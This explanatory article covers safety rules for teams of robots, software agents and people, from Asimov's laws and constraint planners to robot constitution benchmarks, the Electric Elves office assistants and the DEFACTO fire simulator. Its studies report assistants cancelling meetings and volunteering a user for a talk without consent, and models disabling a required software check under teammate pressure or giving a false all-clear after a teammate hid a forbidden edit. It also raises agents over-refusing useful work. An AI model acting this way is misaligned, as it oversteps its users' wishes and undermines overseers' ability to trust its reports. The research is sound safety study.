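# Safety rules for teams of robots, software agents and people: how rules written for one robot and one person are extended and enforced

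## Safety rules for one robot and one person, and what a team changes

Safety rules for robots are instructions or built-in limits meant to keep a machine that chooses its own actions from injuring people or damaging what they value. Most describe one person giving an order and one robot carrying it out without hurting anybody. But several machines now often work at once on factory floors, on public roads and inside company software. A rule that is clear for one machine can fail to specify which of five must act, or who is at fault if none does.

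Here, an *agent* is a robot or program that chooses its own actions towards a goal. A *team* is any set of agents and people whose actions affect a common task, space or resource, whether or not they share a goal. For example, two robotaxis from rival firms at the same junction are a team.

### Asimov's laws and a planner that keeps the first of them

The best-known rules come from fiction. In his 1942 short story "Runaround", Isaac Asimov set out three laws of robotics. The first law says that a robot must not injure a human being or, by failing to act, let one come to harm. The second says that it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. The third says that it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two. In the story, this ranking fails to settle what a robot called Speedy should do. Speedy has orders to fetch fuel on Mercury but senses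 danger at the fuel pool, and it runs in circles around the pool until a man deliberately walks into the same danger and the first law overrides the other two.

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994), two computer scientists at the University of Washington, made an early attempt to turn the first law into working software. They worked with planners, which are programs that search for a sequence of actions leading from a known starting state to a goal. They gave the planner two kinds of constraint rather than having it score every possible outcome, because finding the best plan may require examining all of them.

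The stricter one, `dont-disturb`, names a condition that the agent must never make false. Let $W_0$ be the state of the world when the order arrives and $W_j$ the state after the plan's $j$-th action. A plan satisfies `dont-disturb(C)` if, for every step $j$ and every object $\theta$ to which the condition $C$ could apply,

$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } W_j \models C\theta .$$

Under `dont-disturb`, whatever held at the start must still hold after each step, but the agent need not repair what was already broken. The weaker constraint, `restore`, applies only at the end of the plan, when the agent must, for example, close the drawers it opened and compress the files it unpacked. A direct order overrides `restore` but not `dont-disturb`, which outranks orders as Asimov's first law does.

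Suppose a user tells the program to free up disk space, under the constraint that every file must either exist on disk or have a copy on tape. Deleting `paper.tex` would break the constraint. The planner checks whether the bad effect was already true at the start, tries to avoid the circumstances in which the action has that effect, and looks for an extra step that makes the effect harmless. If none of these works, it drops the action. Here only the last two responses are possible, so the planner can either copy the file to tape before deleting it or leave it alone.

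All this rests on the usual assumptions of such planners, including that the agent knows the starting state completely and is the only cause of change. Take the second assumption away and the tape example fails. One agent deletes the file after checking that a tape copy exists, while another wipes the tape after checking that the file is on disk. Each plan satisfies the constraint when judged alone, and the file is gone. (Researchers have since proved the general point, that agents which are each safe alone need not be safe together.)

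To cover other agents, Weld and Etzioni suggested giving each constraint an extra argument that names whose conduct it covers. Setting it to `everyone` would have the agent prevent violations by anybody. They also saw problems with this idea. The agent does not know what other users are trying to do, so it might tidy away things still in use, which people would probably find extremely annoying. An agent with incomplete information might also refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers it could prevent. These problems arise from the second half of Asimov's first law, which forbids allowing harm through inaction. An agent can always obey a `dont-disturb` constraint on its own conduct by doing nothing, but doing nothing can violate a duty to prevent harm from other sources.

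### Constitutions for robots

Roboticists also objected in 2009 that they could not build Asimov's laws into machines because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that large language models have largely removed this objection. They use the term "constitution" for a list of rules in ordinary language that a developer places at the start of the prompt for the model that controls the robot.

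Their team at Google DeepMind generated such rules from data. They took photographs of homes and offices, had a model propose a dangerous change, such as a small child next to the robot, and had an image generator add it to the photograph. The model then wrote good and bad instructions for the scene, along with rules that would exclude the bad ones. The same process produced a test, the ASIMOV benchmark, which measures how often a model agrees with people about whether an instruction is undesirable. The best generated constitution reached 84.3% agreement, higher than human-written constitutions or no constitution. An automatic procedure that amends the rules raised one generated constitution from 68.7% to 80.6%. These scores measure how well a model judges instructions, which is easier than carrying them out safely.

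*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor, ASIMOV-2.0, that is closer to what a robot has to do. It is built from hospital injury reports and industrial safety standards, and has 319 written scenarios, 287 short videos, and 164 images that each come with a physical limit, such as lifting up to 10 kg per arm and nothing over 20 kg. On average, the leading models of September 2025 identified the likely injury in 92.3% of written scenarios. When asked to point at objects they could safely handle, models broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

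In July 2026, Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, announced ASIMOV-Agentic, the newest of the ASIMOV tests. It tests whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe calls to the robot's tools, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when unsure. The same release let different robots work together and hand tasks to one another, but the announcement describes safety tests only for the judgement of one model directing a robot, not for the teamwork. The constitutions are also written for a single robot, with rules that begin "I should".

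### Three issues in applying the laws to a team

In *Asimovian Multiagents*, Schurr, Varakantham and colleagues (2006) set out to apply Asimov's first two laws to mixed teams of people and agents, and identified three obstacles. First, Asimov wrote the laws for one robot and one human. Second, key notions such as "harm" are abstract, and a working system needs concrete definitions of them. Third, neither agents nor people have perfect information, so they must apply the laws while uncertain of the facts.

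Research on single robots has made some progress in defining harm. Weld and Etzioni let the user list the conditions that matter, which is exact but misses anything left off the list. Sermanet and colleagues rely on human judgements, which cover more cases but are less exact. Uncertainty is harder to handle. Weld and Etzioni assumed there was none, and the models that Jindal and colleagues tested did much worse when the danger appeared in a video, as it would to a robot in a room, than when it was described in a sentence. Accuracy fell by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and by 40 for GPT-5.

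A team makes the uncertainty worse, because each robot now has to guess at the other robots as well as at the world.

### Three robots and a fallen person

Three robots are working in a hall when a person falls and does not get up. All three detect the fall, and all three have the rule that they must not allow harm through inaction. Write $a_i = 1$ if robot $i$ goes to help and $a_i = 0$ if it does not. The rule has at least three readings:

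- Every robot must act: $a_1 = a_2 = a_3 = 1$.
- Some robot must act: $a_1 + a_2 + a_3 \geq 1$.
- A named robot, say robot 2, must act: $a_2 = 1$.

If every robot must act, each has an *individual obligation*, a duty it must fulfil whatever the others do. Three robots that follow this rule all converge on someone lying on the floor, where they get in the way of each other and of a human first-aider. If two of them start to lift the person, each may stay within its own force limit, but the person feels the combined force. The robots also leave whatever they were doing before, such as holding a load, unattended. Adding a fourth robot would make these problems worse.

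If the rule means that some robot must act, the obligation is *collective*, so the group holds it and one or more members must fulfil it. This is usually what a sensible person would mean by the rule, and researchers have built a prototype for a Mars crew around a duty of this kind. The problem is that no particular robot has to act.

People may be slower to report an emergency when they believe others could report it too. In Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), students listened over an intercom while another participant seemed to have a seizure. Of those who believed they alone could hear it, 85% reported it before the victim's microphone went dead, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening. Each group had only thirteen students, but the difference is large. Darley and Latané suggested that bystanders share both the responsibility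 and the potential blame, and that each can assume someone they can't see has already gone for help.

A victim needs at least one observer to help. Darley and Latané calculated the chance of this as $1 - (1 - P)^n$, where $n$ is the number of observers and $P$ is the chance that each one helps. With $P = 0.31$ and $n = 5$ this gives 84%, practically the same as for the lone listener. But the group is slower. After 45 seconds a lone listener had helped in about half the cases, while they calculated that a group of five would have given no help by then.

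Game theorists study the same structure as the volunteer's dilemma. In the three-player version in *Coopshift* (2026), a paper on cooperation between language models, everyone receives a benefit $B$ if at least one player volunteers, and each volunteer pays a cost $c$. The stable outcomes without chance have exactly one volunteer, but nothing in the game settles who it is. Suppose, then, that all three volunteer with the same probability $p$. Each is indifferent when the sure payoff from volunteering equals the expected payoff from waiting:

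$$B - c = B\,[1 - (1-p)^2], \quad \text{so} \quad (1-p)^2 = c/B .$$

With $B = 4$ and $c = 1.5$, each player volunteers about 39% of the time, and nobody volunteers about 23% of the time. With two players, nobody volunteers 14% of the time, so adding a player makes failure more likely. Experiments with people support only part of this prediction. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), they show that each person volunteers less in a larger group but typically do not show that the group fails more often.

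Robots can get stuck even when none of them is reluctant to act. If three identical robots follow the rule "go if nobody else is going" and check at the same moment, each sees nobody going and they all set off. Each then sees the others moving, so they all stop.

Naming one robot breaks the tie, and there is recent evidence from software agents that it helps. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The job was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program could not both catch nearly every case and stay under a cost limit, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The drop was about 35 points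 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and no more than about 5 with two less capable models.

The remedies that Srinivasan and colleagues tried correspond fairly closely to the readings of the fallen-person rule. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close the gap between the team and the single agent. Appointing one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked on three of the five models and unevenly on the other two. Only a lead combined with a written safety specification closed the gap reliably. This was a programming task, so the results are not evidence about collisions, but they do suggest that telling every member about a collective duty is not enough to ensure that the team fulfils it.

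A robot named in a rule may have a flat battery or a blocked view, so the rule also needs a backup robot and a way to alert it. The rule could instead assign the task to whichever robot is nearest, but with imperfect position estimates, two robots may each calculate that the other is nearer, and then neither acts.

### Norms, and two ways to enforce them

Each reading of the fallen-person rule is a *norm*, a rule about what agents must, may or must not do, which they can break. *Enforcement* is whatever makes a norm effective even though agents can break it. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between preventing violations and leaving them possible but attaching consequences to them. A *sanction* is a penalty for violating a norm, such as a fine, removal from the team or loss of influence.

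Prevention needs a *guard*, a component that removes forbidden options before the agent acts. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built one for robot arms controlled by general-purpose AI models. It checks the user's instruction, then each action the model proposes, then each monitored step, such as opening the gripper. At every check, a fast model scores the proposal's safety from 0 to 1, and the guard blocks anything at or below a threshold. Without the guard, six current models caused harm, or came close enough to be counted as harmful, in 9% to 77% of runs. With it, the rate fell for all six, and four models had no harmful runs on the physical robot. The tests used one arm at a time.

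Prevention works badly when a rule needs an exception that nobody foresaw. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on rules for software agents, gives the example of a driver who needs to break the speed limit in an emergency. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that their model halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes only when the area is clear. That is a good rule for a factory, but taken literally it would also stop a robot that has come to help the fallen person.

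Sanctions can allow for exceptions. Yan and colleagues give an example in which an agent, alice, has three seconds to reach a required state. If it fails, and is not in an emergency, it incurs a fine. A second agent, bob, then has two seconds to collect the fine, and if bob fails, the penalty is removal from the system. The enforcer's duties therefore have to be enforced too, and the designer has to decide how many levels of enforcement to include. Sanctions are also applied only after the harm, and they influence only agents programmed to take penalties into account.

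Both methods work better for individual obligations than for collective ones. A guard on robot 2 has nothing to block when robot 2 stands still, because that is allowed as long as robot 1 or robot 3 helps. If nobody helps, the norm doesn't specify whom to sanction.

### Six questions for any team

The same questions arise whether the team consists of robots in a hall or programs in an office.

- Whom does the rule bind? A robot's constitution binds the model that has it in its prompt. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) proposes rules that bind every agent admitted to a building's systems, whoever built it.
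- How do the members divide the limit? A cap on the force that reaches the fallen person is a different rule from the same cap on each robot.
- Who must act: every member, some member or a named one?
- Whose order counts? Asimov's second law has no answer for two people who disagree, and numbers can sway a machine. In a test in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 agreed to disable a required software check in 22% of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43% to 48% when four or more backed the request. The safety rule was the same throughout.
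- Who checks? In another test in the same paper, a model reviewed its teammates' work, and one of them had deleted the evidence of a forbidden edit. Opus 5.5 and a second Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, wrongly gave the all-clear in none of the runs with one or four teammates and in 74% of those with sixteen.
- Who answers for a failure? If the person lay there and no robot came, the maker, the operator and whoever wrote "some robot must act" can each point to somebody else.

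## Office assistants that served one user at the team's expense

Electric Elves was a team of software agents that handled meetings, talks and lunch orders for a research group at the University of Southern California. It ran around the clock from June to December 2000. *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes about 15 agents. Nine were personal assistants that each worked for one person, and the others included a flight tracker and a scheduler.

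Each personal assistant was named Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. It tracked its user's location through the calendar, a GPS device, infrared sensors in the building and activity on the user's computer. It could send the user questions at a workstation, on a mobile phone or on a Palm handheld.

### What an assistant could decide

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) lists four decisions Friday had to make: whether its user would reach a meeting on time, whether the user was willing to take on an open job such as giving a talk, when to close the auction that assigned such a job, and what to order for lunch. The decision about meetings was the most frequent and the hardest. Friday could tell the other attendees that its user was or wasn't coming, delay the meeting, cancel it, or ask the user.

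A bad decision about a meeting affects everyone invited, whereas a bad lunch order mostly affects the person who eats it. If Friday wrongly announces that its user is coming, the others wait, and if it delays the meeting, it disrupts all their schedules. Asking the user can also keep the others waiting until the answer arrives.

*Adjustable autonomy* is a design in which an agent decides when to act itself and when to hand a decision to a person. Most earlier work on it had considered one agent and one user, and gave the agent a single choice between acting and asking the user and waiting. That is reasonable if the user answers promptly and nobody else depends on the answer, but neither was true in Electric Elves.

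### Cancelled meetings and almost fifty delays

Whenever a decision came up, the first version of Friday recorded about a dozen features of the situation and asked its user what they wanted and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. C4.5, a standard learning program, used the answers to build two decision trees, one for what to do and one for whether to ask first.

Early tests went well. But when the second tree told Friday to ask, it waited for a reply without any limit, while colleagues gathered at the meeting place and heard nothing. The researchers therefore added a time limit of five minutes, after which Friday acted on the first tree. This helped, but in continuous use the system still failed badly. Scerri and colleagues report four cases:

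- Tambe's assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- Pynadath's assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit expired and forced it to choose.
- One assistant delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's assistant volunteered him for a talk that he did not want to give, after another bad generalisation and another expired time limit.

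The repeated delays are the most interesting case because Friday was applying its learned rule correctly. Each delay was only five minutes, but almost fifty of them added up to about four hours, and the rule did not account for the nuisance to the other participants.

The time limit had a different flaw. Friday consulted its user about decisions the user had not trusted it to make alone, and an expired limit left those same decisions to Friday. Scerri and colleagues accept that C4.5 might eventually have learned to balance all these considerations, but only with a very large amount of training data. Four incidents cannot establish a failure rate, but they show that neither waiting forever nor a fixed time limit was good enough.

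### Strategies that pass control back and forth

The researchers replaced the single choice with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence of steps that either give the decision to a person or agent or change the team's arrangements to allow more time. Here $e$ means asking the user, $A$ means letting the agent decide, and $D$ means changing the arrangements, for example by delaying the meeting. The first version of Friday used the strategy $e$. After the researchers added the time limit, it used $e(5)A$, which meant asking the user, waiting up to five minutes, and then deciding itself. Under a longer strategy such as $eDeA$, the agent asks the user, delays the meeting, gives the user more time to answer, and then decides.

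To compare strategies, the agent needs four things. $P(t)$ is the probability density of the user replying at time $t$. $EQ_e(t)$ and $EQ_A(t)$ are the expected quality of a decision by the user and by the agent, taking into account how likely each is to be wrong and how much an error would cost. $W(t)$ is the cost to the team of having no decision until time $t$. Finally, each change of arrangements has a price, $D_{cost}$, and a size, $D_{value}$, which is the amount of time it buys. The expected value of asking and then taking the decision back at time $T$ is

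$$EU_{eA} = \int_0^T P(t)\,[EQ_e(t) - W(t)]\,dt \;+\; [EQ_A(T) - W(T)]\int_T^\infty P(t)\,dt .$$

The first term covers the cases where the user replies in time, and the second covers the cases where the agent has to decide. If the agent changes the arrangements at time $\Delta$, the cost of a decision at a later time $t$ is no longer $W(t)$ but

$$W(\Delta) + [W(t - D_{value}) - W(\Delta - D_{value})] + D_{cost}.$$

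The team's total loss is the sum of the losses from the waiting so far, from further waiting (calculated as if the clock had been set back by $D_{value}$), and from the disruption.

### Five colleagues wait for one user

Suppose five colleagues are in the meeting room at the scheduled start, and the user is missing. All values are in minutes of working time. Each minute without a decision wastes five minutes, one per colleague, so the total waste is $W(t) = 5t$ at $t$ minutes after the start and zero before it. A decision by the user is worth 50 and a decision by the assistant 20, since the assistant may be wrong. If the meeting is delayed by 15 minutes, each colleague spends two minutes rearranging their schedule, 10 in all, but can go back to their desk.

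How long the user takes to reply depends on where the user is. Scerri and colleagues put the average reply time at five minutes at the workstation and an hour on the handheld. They assume that the chance of a reply in the next minute stays the same however long the question has been open, which gives $P(t) = \rho e^{-\rho t}$, with $\rho = 1/5$ for the workstation and $1/60$ for the handheld.

Take the strategy $e(5)A$ with the user at the workstation. The chance of a reply within five minutes is $1 - e^{-1}$, or 63%, so the expected quality of the decision is $0.63 \times 50 + 0.37 \times 20 \approx 39$. The colleagues wait 3.2 minutes on average, which costs 15.8. The strategy is therefore worth about 23. The same calculation for the others gives:

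| Strategy | User at workstation | User on handheld |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant decides at once | 20 | 20 |
| Ask, wait up to 5 minutes, then decide | 23 | −2 |
| Ask and wait indefinitely | 25 | −250 |
| Delay by 15 minutes and ask, then decide if there is no reply | 39 | 17 |

If the user is at the workstation, the assistant should delay the meeting and ask. If the user is on the handheld, a reply within 15 minutes is too unlikely to justify the disruption, so the assistant should decide alone.

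If $W$ and $D_{cost}$ are set to zero, the calculation ignores the colleagues, and asking and waiting indefinitely is worth 50 in both columns, more than any other strategy. The first version's endless waiting was therefore the best behaviour for an assistant that counted only the quality of its user's decision. Repeated delays would also carry no penalty, whereas at 10 each, almost fifty of them add up to a penalty of nearly 500.

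Scerri and colleagues also derive a general rule that an agent should take back a decision once the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the gap in quality between the user's decision and its own. Here the gap is 30. At the workstation, the loss from further waiting averages 25, so if the assistant cannot delay the meeting, it should leave the decision with the user. With seven colleagues in the room, the loss would be 35, and the assistant should decide at once.

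In the researchers' estimates for the office, delaying the decision helped much less than in this example. For a small meeting with the user in the office, asking and then deciding scored 41.9, and adding a delay raised this only to 42.05. For a user away from the department, a delay made the result worse. In every case they calculated, waiting indefinitely was by far the worst strategy. The researchers also generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers and found that the best strategy passed control more than once in 70% of cases, so their office was not the only setting that needed such strategies.

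### The decision process behind the repair

A user on the way to a meeting doesn't stay in one place, so the best strategy can change from minute to minute. The researchers handled this with a *Markov decision process*, a model in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and the action the agent takes. For a meeting, it has these parts:

- **States** record the time, who has control of the decision, any reply, the original and current meeting times, whether the meeting has taken place, and the user's location. Each meeting had 2,800 states, mainly because the model divided time very finely.
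- **Actions** are to ask, wait, delay the meeting by various amounts, cancel it, or announce that the user will or will not attend.
- **Probabilities** describe how likely the user is to reply, or to move from the office to the meeting room, in the next interval.
- **Rewards** give credit for a meeting that takes place and more if the user is there. They subtract the colleagues' waiting time, the disruption from each delay and the cost of each message to the user.

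A procedure called value iteration then finds the best action in every state. It starts with the immediate rewards and repeatedly updates the value $U$ of each state $s$:

$$U(s) \leftarrow \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} M^a_{ss'}\, U(s') \Big],$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ and $M^a_{ss'}$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$. The result is a *policy*, which specifies one action for each state. Chalupsky and colleagues give an example. If the user has not arrived five minutes before the meeting, Friday asks what to do. At the scheduled start it waits. If the user is still missing five minutes later, it delays the meeting by 15 minutes without asking again.

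The penalty for a delay depended on how many delays there had already been, and the researchers made it infinite from the fourth delay on. The model therefore ruled out a repeat of the almost fifty delays with an outright ban as well as a penalty.

How often Friday asked for help also depended on the penalty for a delay. It asked most often when the penalty was moderate, because the right choice was then least certain. When the penalty was small, it could delay without asking because a mistake would do little harm, and when the penalty was very large, it could confidently decide against a delay.

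### How well it worked

Over the seven months, the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed, and for most users the assistant made at least half of those delays on its own. Scerri and colleagues report that none of the four failures happened again after the decision process replaced the decision trees. The remaining errors were typically small, such as asking the user a few minutes too early.

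This is decent evidence that the repair worked in one office, but the ten users belonged to the research group that built the system, and the study had no comparison group. The researchers also chose the rewards by hand. When they varied the value of holding a meeting without the user, the policy sometimes changed sharply, although it was stable around the setting they used.

The researchers found that the auctions hardly needed the decision process. The costs and the pattern of bids varied little from one auction to the next, so three lines of code that followed the strategy $eA$ closed the auctions within a few hours of the time the full model chose.

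The rewards also left out other effects on users. Some users began arriving a minute or two early, in case their assistant decided they were late and delayed the meeting. Users also felt they had less privacy, because the assistants posted their locations on a web page. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a retrospective on the project, includes privacy and office social norms among its main lessons. The AI Incident Database's *Machine Personal Assistants Failed to Maintain Social Norms* lists the project as an incident for these reasons. *Registro de citas para el Incidente 44* gives a longer description, adding that the agents revealed a ranking of employees by value, which helped to settle conflicts between meetings. Numbers of this kind seem hard to avoid altogether. To decide whether five people should wait for a sixth, an agent needs some estimate of how much the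 sixth matters to the meeting, and the decision process included a term for this.

### Constraints that a user can add

Some users wanted firmer control than a set of prices gave them. Few people can express their wishes as rewards and probabilities, but anyone can ask for no meetings at noon. Scerri and colleagues therefore let users add four kinds of safety constraint:

- A *forbidden state* is one that the agent must never reach, such as a meeting at noon.
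- A *forbidden action* is one that the agent must never take in a given state. For example, a user could forbid everything except asking when the user is in the office at meeting time.
- A *required state* is one that the agent must eventually reach.
- A *required action* is one that the agent must eventually take in a given state.

Weld and Etzioni had assumed that an agent knows exactly what its actions will do. Friday did not know whether its user would reply or turn up, so its constraints refer to probabilities. Under a policy $P$ that starts from state $s_i$, a forbidden state $s_f$ must satisfy

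$$\Pr(s_i \to^* s_f \mid P) = 0,$$

where $\to^*$ means "eventually reaches". For a required state the probability must be 1. The constraints on actions have the same form, except that the event is reaching the state and then taking the action there.

To enforce prohibitions and requirements, the algorithm gives each state three values, $\langle F, N, U \rangle$, instead of one. $F$ is true if the agent might violate a prohibition from that state onwards, $N$ is the set of requirements it is sure to meet, and $U$ is the expected reward. When the algorithm compares two actions, it first prefers one that keeps $F$ false, then one that meets more requirements. It uses expected reward only to break ties that remain.

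Prohibitions also spread backwards from later states to earlier ones. Suppose a user forbids meetings at noon, and a meeting is due at 11:30. Friday must not delay it by 30 minutes. It may delay it by 15, unless other constraints rule out every action available at 11:45. In that case, the 11:45 state is also forbidden, as is any action that might lead to it. Requirements spread backwards more strictly, because a state counts as meeting a requirement only if it does so itself or if every state that could follow does.

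Scerri and colleagues prove that an agent following the resulting policy from a given state has zero probability of violating a prohibition if and only if $F$ is false in that state. They also prove that the agent is certain to meet every requirement if and only if $N$ contains them all. The agent can therefore check in advance whether it can keep all its constraints and warn the user if it can't.

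Constraints also save computing time. The researchers combined ten constraints from all the users and applied them to one version of the meeting model. This removed 1,180 of its 2,760 states and cut the time needed to compute a policy by 28%.

### What the guarantee leaves open

Both theorems are about the model, so they protect people only as far as the model is right. For prohibitions, the exact probabilities don't matter, but the algorithm leaves out any outcome that the model treats as impossible. If the model puts the chance of an outcome at 1% when it is really 30%, the algorithm still takes that outcome into account, though the resulting policy may be poor.

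Other agents can also cause outcomes that the user has forbidden. In the general model, only the agent's own delays change when the team expects to meet. Suppose Friday moves a meeting from 11:30 to 11:45, which its user allows, and a colleague's assistant then moves it to noon. The user gets the forbidden lunchtime meeting, although Friday followed a policy that provably had no chance of producing one. Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out other agents' reasoning and call this a key issue for future work. Weld and Etzioni's planner had the same weakness.

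Constraints from different users can also conflict, as they can when today's assistants act for different people. Suppose Ann forbids any meeting between noon and one, while Ben, who teaches until noon, requires this one to start at 12:00. If one agent has both constraints, the algorithm keeps Ann's and breaks Ben's, because it ranks prohibitions above requirements. A designer can reverse that order, but the result still depends on how each person phrased the constraint, not on who has the better reason. Ben could rephrase his as a ban on starting before noon. If a third colleague then forbids moving the meeting to the afternoon or cancelling it, every option breaks a prohibition, and the algorithm treats all such violations as equally bad. It can report the conflict but has no rule for deciding whose constraint to break.

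An assistant that has only its own user's constraints may not detect a conflict with another user's. Ann's assistant and Ben's can each compute a policy that satisfies every constraint it has, even though the two policies require different start times for the same meeting.

Even a single user's constraint can undo the repair. The colleagues' lost time is part of the expected reward $U$, which the algorithm considers last. Suppose a user allows the assistant only to ask questions during the first hour after a meeting was due to start, and then ignores the questions. The five colleagues lose 300 minutes between them, just as they might have with the first version of Friday. The assistant satisfies every constraint and both theorems remain true, but it cannot refuse an order that harms the team. Researchers later studied this problem with simulated fire crews.

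## Simulated fire crews and the harmful order

DEFACTO was a simulator for training incident commanders, the fire officers who direct all the crews at a large emergency. Milind Tambe and Paul Scerri, who had both worked on Electric Elves, built it with colleagues in Los Angeles and Pittsburgh. The scenario behind it was a missile attack on an airliner landing at Los Angeles, with fires breaking out in many places at once. *The DEFACTO System* (Schurr, Marecki and colleagues, 2005) reports that the city's fire department then trained for such events by projecting a photograph of the disaster on a screen, while firefighters came off duty to play the other crews over the radio. DEFACTO replaced those firefighters with software agents, each driving one simulated fire engine.

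In Electric Elves, each assistant served one user, and the harm fell on the rest of the team. In the fire simulation, one person commands the whole team, so a bad order can misdirect every fire engine at once and harm people in a building the commander has never looked at.

### How the engines divide the work

Each engine has a *proxy*, a program that represents it in the team. The proxy exchanges messages with other proxies, records what it believes about the situation, and works out who should do what. Proxies make the great majority of decisions themselves but pass some to people, an arrangement called adjustable autonomy. For example, Schurr, Marecki and colleagues write in *The Future of Disaster Response* that the person who would have to enter a burning building should decide whether to accept the job of rescuing someone from it.

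The proxies work from shared plans. A plan for fighting a fire might list three roles (check for civilians, shut off gas and power, spray water) and the order in which they must happen. It doesn't say which engine takes which role. The proxies settle that by passing tokens, one for each role:

1. The first proxy to receive a token sets a threshold, the minimum capability an engine needs for that role.
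2. A proxy whose engine falls below the threshold passes the token on.
3. A proxy whose engine meets the threshold keeps the token. If its engine now has more roles than its resources allow, it keeps those that make the best use of the engine and passes on the others.

Only one proxy holds a given token at any moment, so each role always has a named holder, unlike under the rule "some robot must help the fallen person". Proxies can still pass a token around for a long time if no engine is capable enough or free, and a fire that nobody has accepted is a natural case to refer to the commander.

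The researchers compared four strategies for deciding which engine goes to which fire:

- **Agents only.** The proxies make every allocation.
- **Commander only.** Every allocation goes straight to the person.
- **Agent, then commander.** Each agent acts individually and passes on any task it cannot perform immediately.
- **Team, then commander.** A task goes round the whole team first and reaches the person only if no agent takes it.

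### What the researchers expected

Schurr and colleagues first wrote down a model of how these strategies should perform. Suppose there are $k$ engines and $m$ tasks, and each engine completes one task per time step. A decision by an agent has quality $q$, and every unfinished task costs one point per step. Over $T$ steps, the agents alone score

$$U_{\text{agents}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\,kq - (m - kt)\,\big].$$

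The commander makes better decisions, of quality $q_H > q$, but starts later, at step $t_H$, and can only keep track of some of the engines. Call that number $h$. It grows with the size of the team but stays below a ceiling set by the person's attention. The commander's score is

$$U_{\text{commander}} = \sum_{t=t_H}^{T} \big[\,h q_H - (m - h(t - t_H))\,\big] - m(t_H - 1),$$

where the last term is the cost of the tasks that sit untouched before the first order.

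Suppose there are 50 tasks, five steps, $q = 10$, $q_H = 25$ and a commander who starts at step 2. With four engines, of which the commander effectively directs three, the commander scores 68 and the agents alone score 10. With ten engines, of which the commander effectively directs four, the commander scores 174 and the agents alone score 400. The commander does better with the small team because of good judgement, but with the large team that judgement can't make up for the six engines that get no useful orders.

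The model therefore predicts that a person's contribution will level off as the team grows. It doesn't predict that the score will fall, because extra engines never reduce $h$ and the model holds $q_H$ constant.

### Two surprises

Three volunteers then commanded the engines in an existing rescue simulator. Each tried the three strategies that involve a person, with teams of 4, 6 and 10 engines, and ran each combination three times. The 27 runs lasted 15 minutes each and, with training, took each volunteer about nine hours. The fires started in the same places every time, and the score was the number of buildings saved. Four engines without a person in command saved 50 buildings.

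With four engines, the strategies that involved the commander beat the agents alone, as the model predicts. With ten engines, the agents alone beat every other strategy for two of the three volunteers. This was the first surprise, because earlier work by some of the same researchers had concluded that human involvement always helps a team of agents.

The second came between four and six engines. The agents alone saved more buildings with six engines than with four, but for two volunteers, both strategies that shared decisions between the agents and the commander saved fewer. The scores recovered with ten engines.

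Schurr and colleagues looked for the cause. The volunteers made effective use of about as many engines with six as with four, so directing fewer engines did not seem to explain it. The researchers also considered whether the volunteers were giving fewer orders. The table shows each volunteer's total allocations with 4, 6 and 10 engines.

| Volunteer | Commander only | Agent, then commander | Team, then commander |
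|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91, 92, 154 | 118, 128, 132 | 104, 83, 64 |
| 2 | 138, 129, 180 | 146, 144, 72 | 109, 120, 38 |
| 3 | 117, 132, 152 | 133, 136, 97 | 116, 58, 57 |

The researchers concluded that the number of orders could not explain the drop, because it was similar with four and six engines. That holds for three of the four cases in which the score fell. In the other case, the third volunteer's orders under "team, then commander" halved from 116 to 58, so fewer orders may well partly explain that drop.

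The volunteers gave about as many orders with six engines as with four, but the orders were worse. Under both shared strategies, the average number of engines at each fire was clearly lower with six engines, and a fire is more likely to go out, and to go out sooner, when more engines are there.

### One allocation worked through

A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Three buildings are burning. Each fire takes 12 units of water to put out and grows by 2 units a minute, and each engine delivers 1 unit a minute. If $n$ engines start at once on one fire, they put it out in $12/(n-2)$ minutes. Two engines can only stop it from growing.

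A commander with four engines sends them all to the first building. They put out the fire in 6 minutes. By then the second fire needs 24 units, which would take the four engines another 12 minutes. When the run ends at 15 minutes, the team has put out one fire and is still working on the second.

With six engines, the commander can put out all three fires by sending every engine to one fire at a time. The first is out after 3 minutes, the second after 7.5 and the third after just over 14. Having more engines makes it tempting to cover every building at once, but if the commander sends two to each, all three fires are still burning after 15 minutes.

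The damage comes from the combination of the six orders. Each order looks harmless by itself because it sends an engine to a real fire, and no engine is idle. A proxy that checks only whether its own order is sensible will not detect the problem.

It is less clear why the real volunteers spread their engines more thinly. They may have done so because, under the shared strategies, the commander is left with the fires that the agents could not cover, and can cover one only by taking engines from somewhere else. The researchers did not test this explanation.

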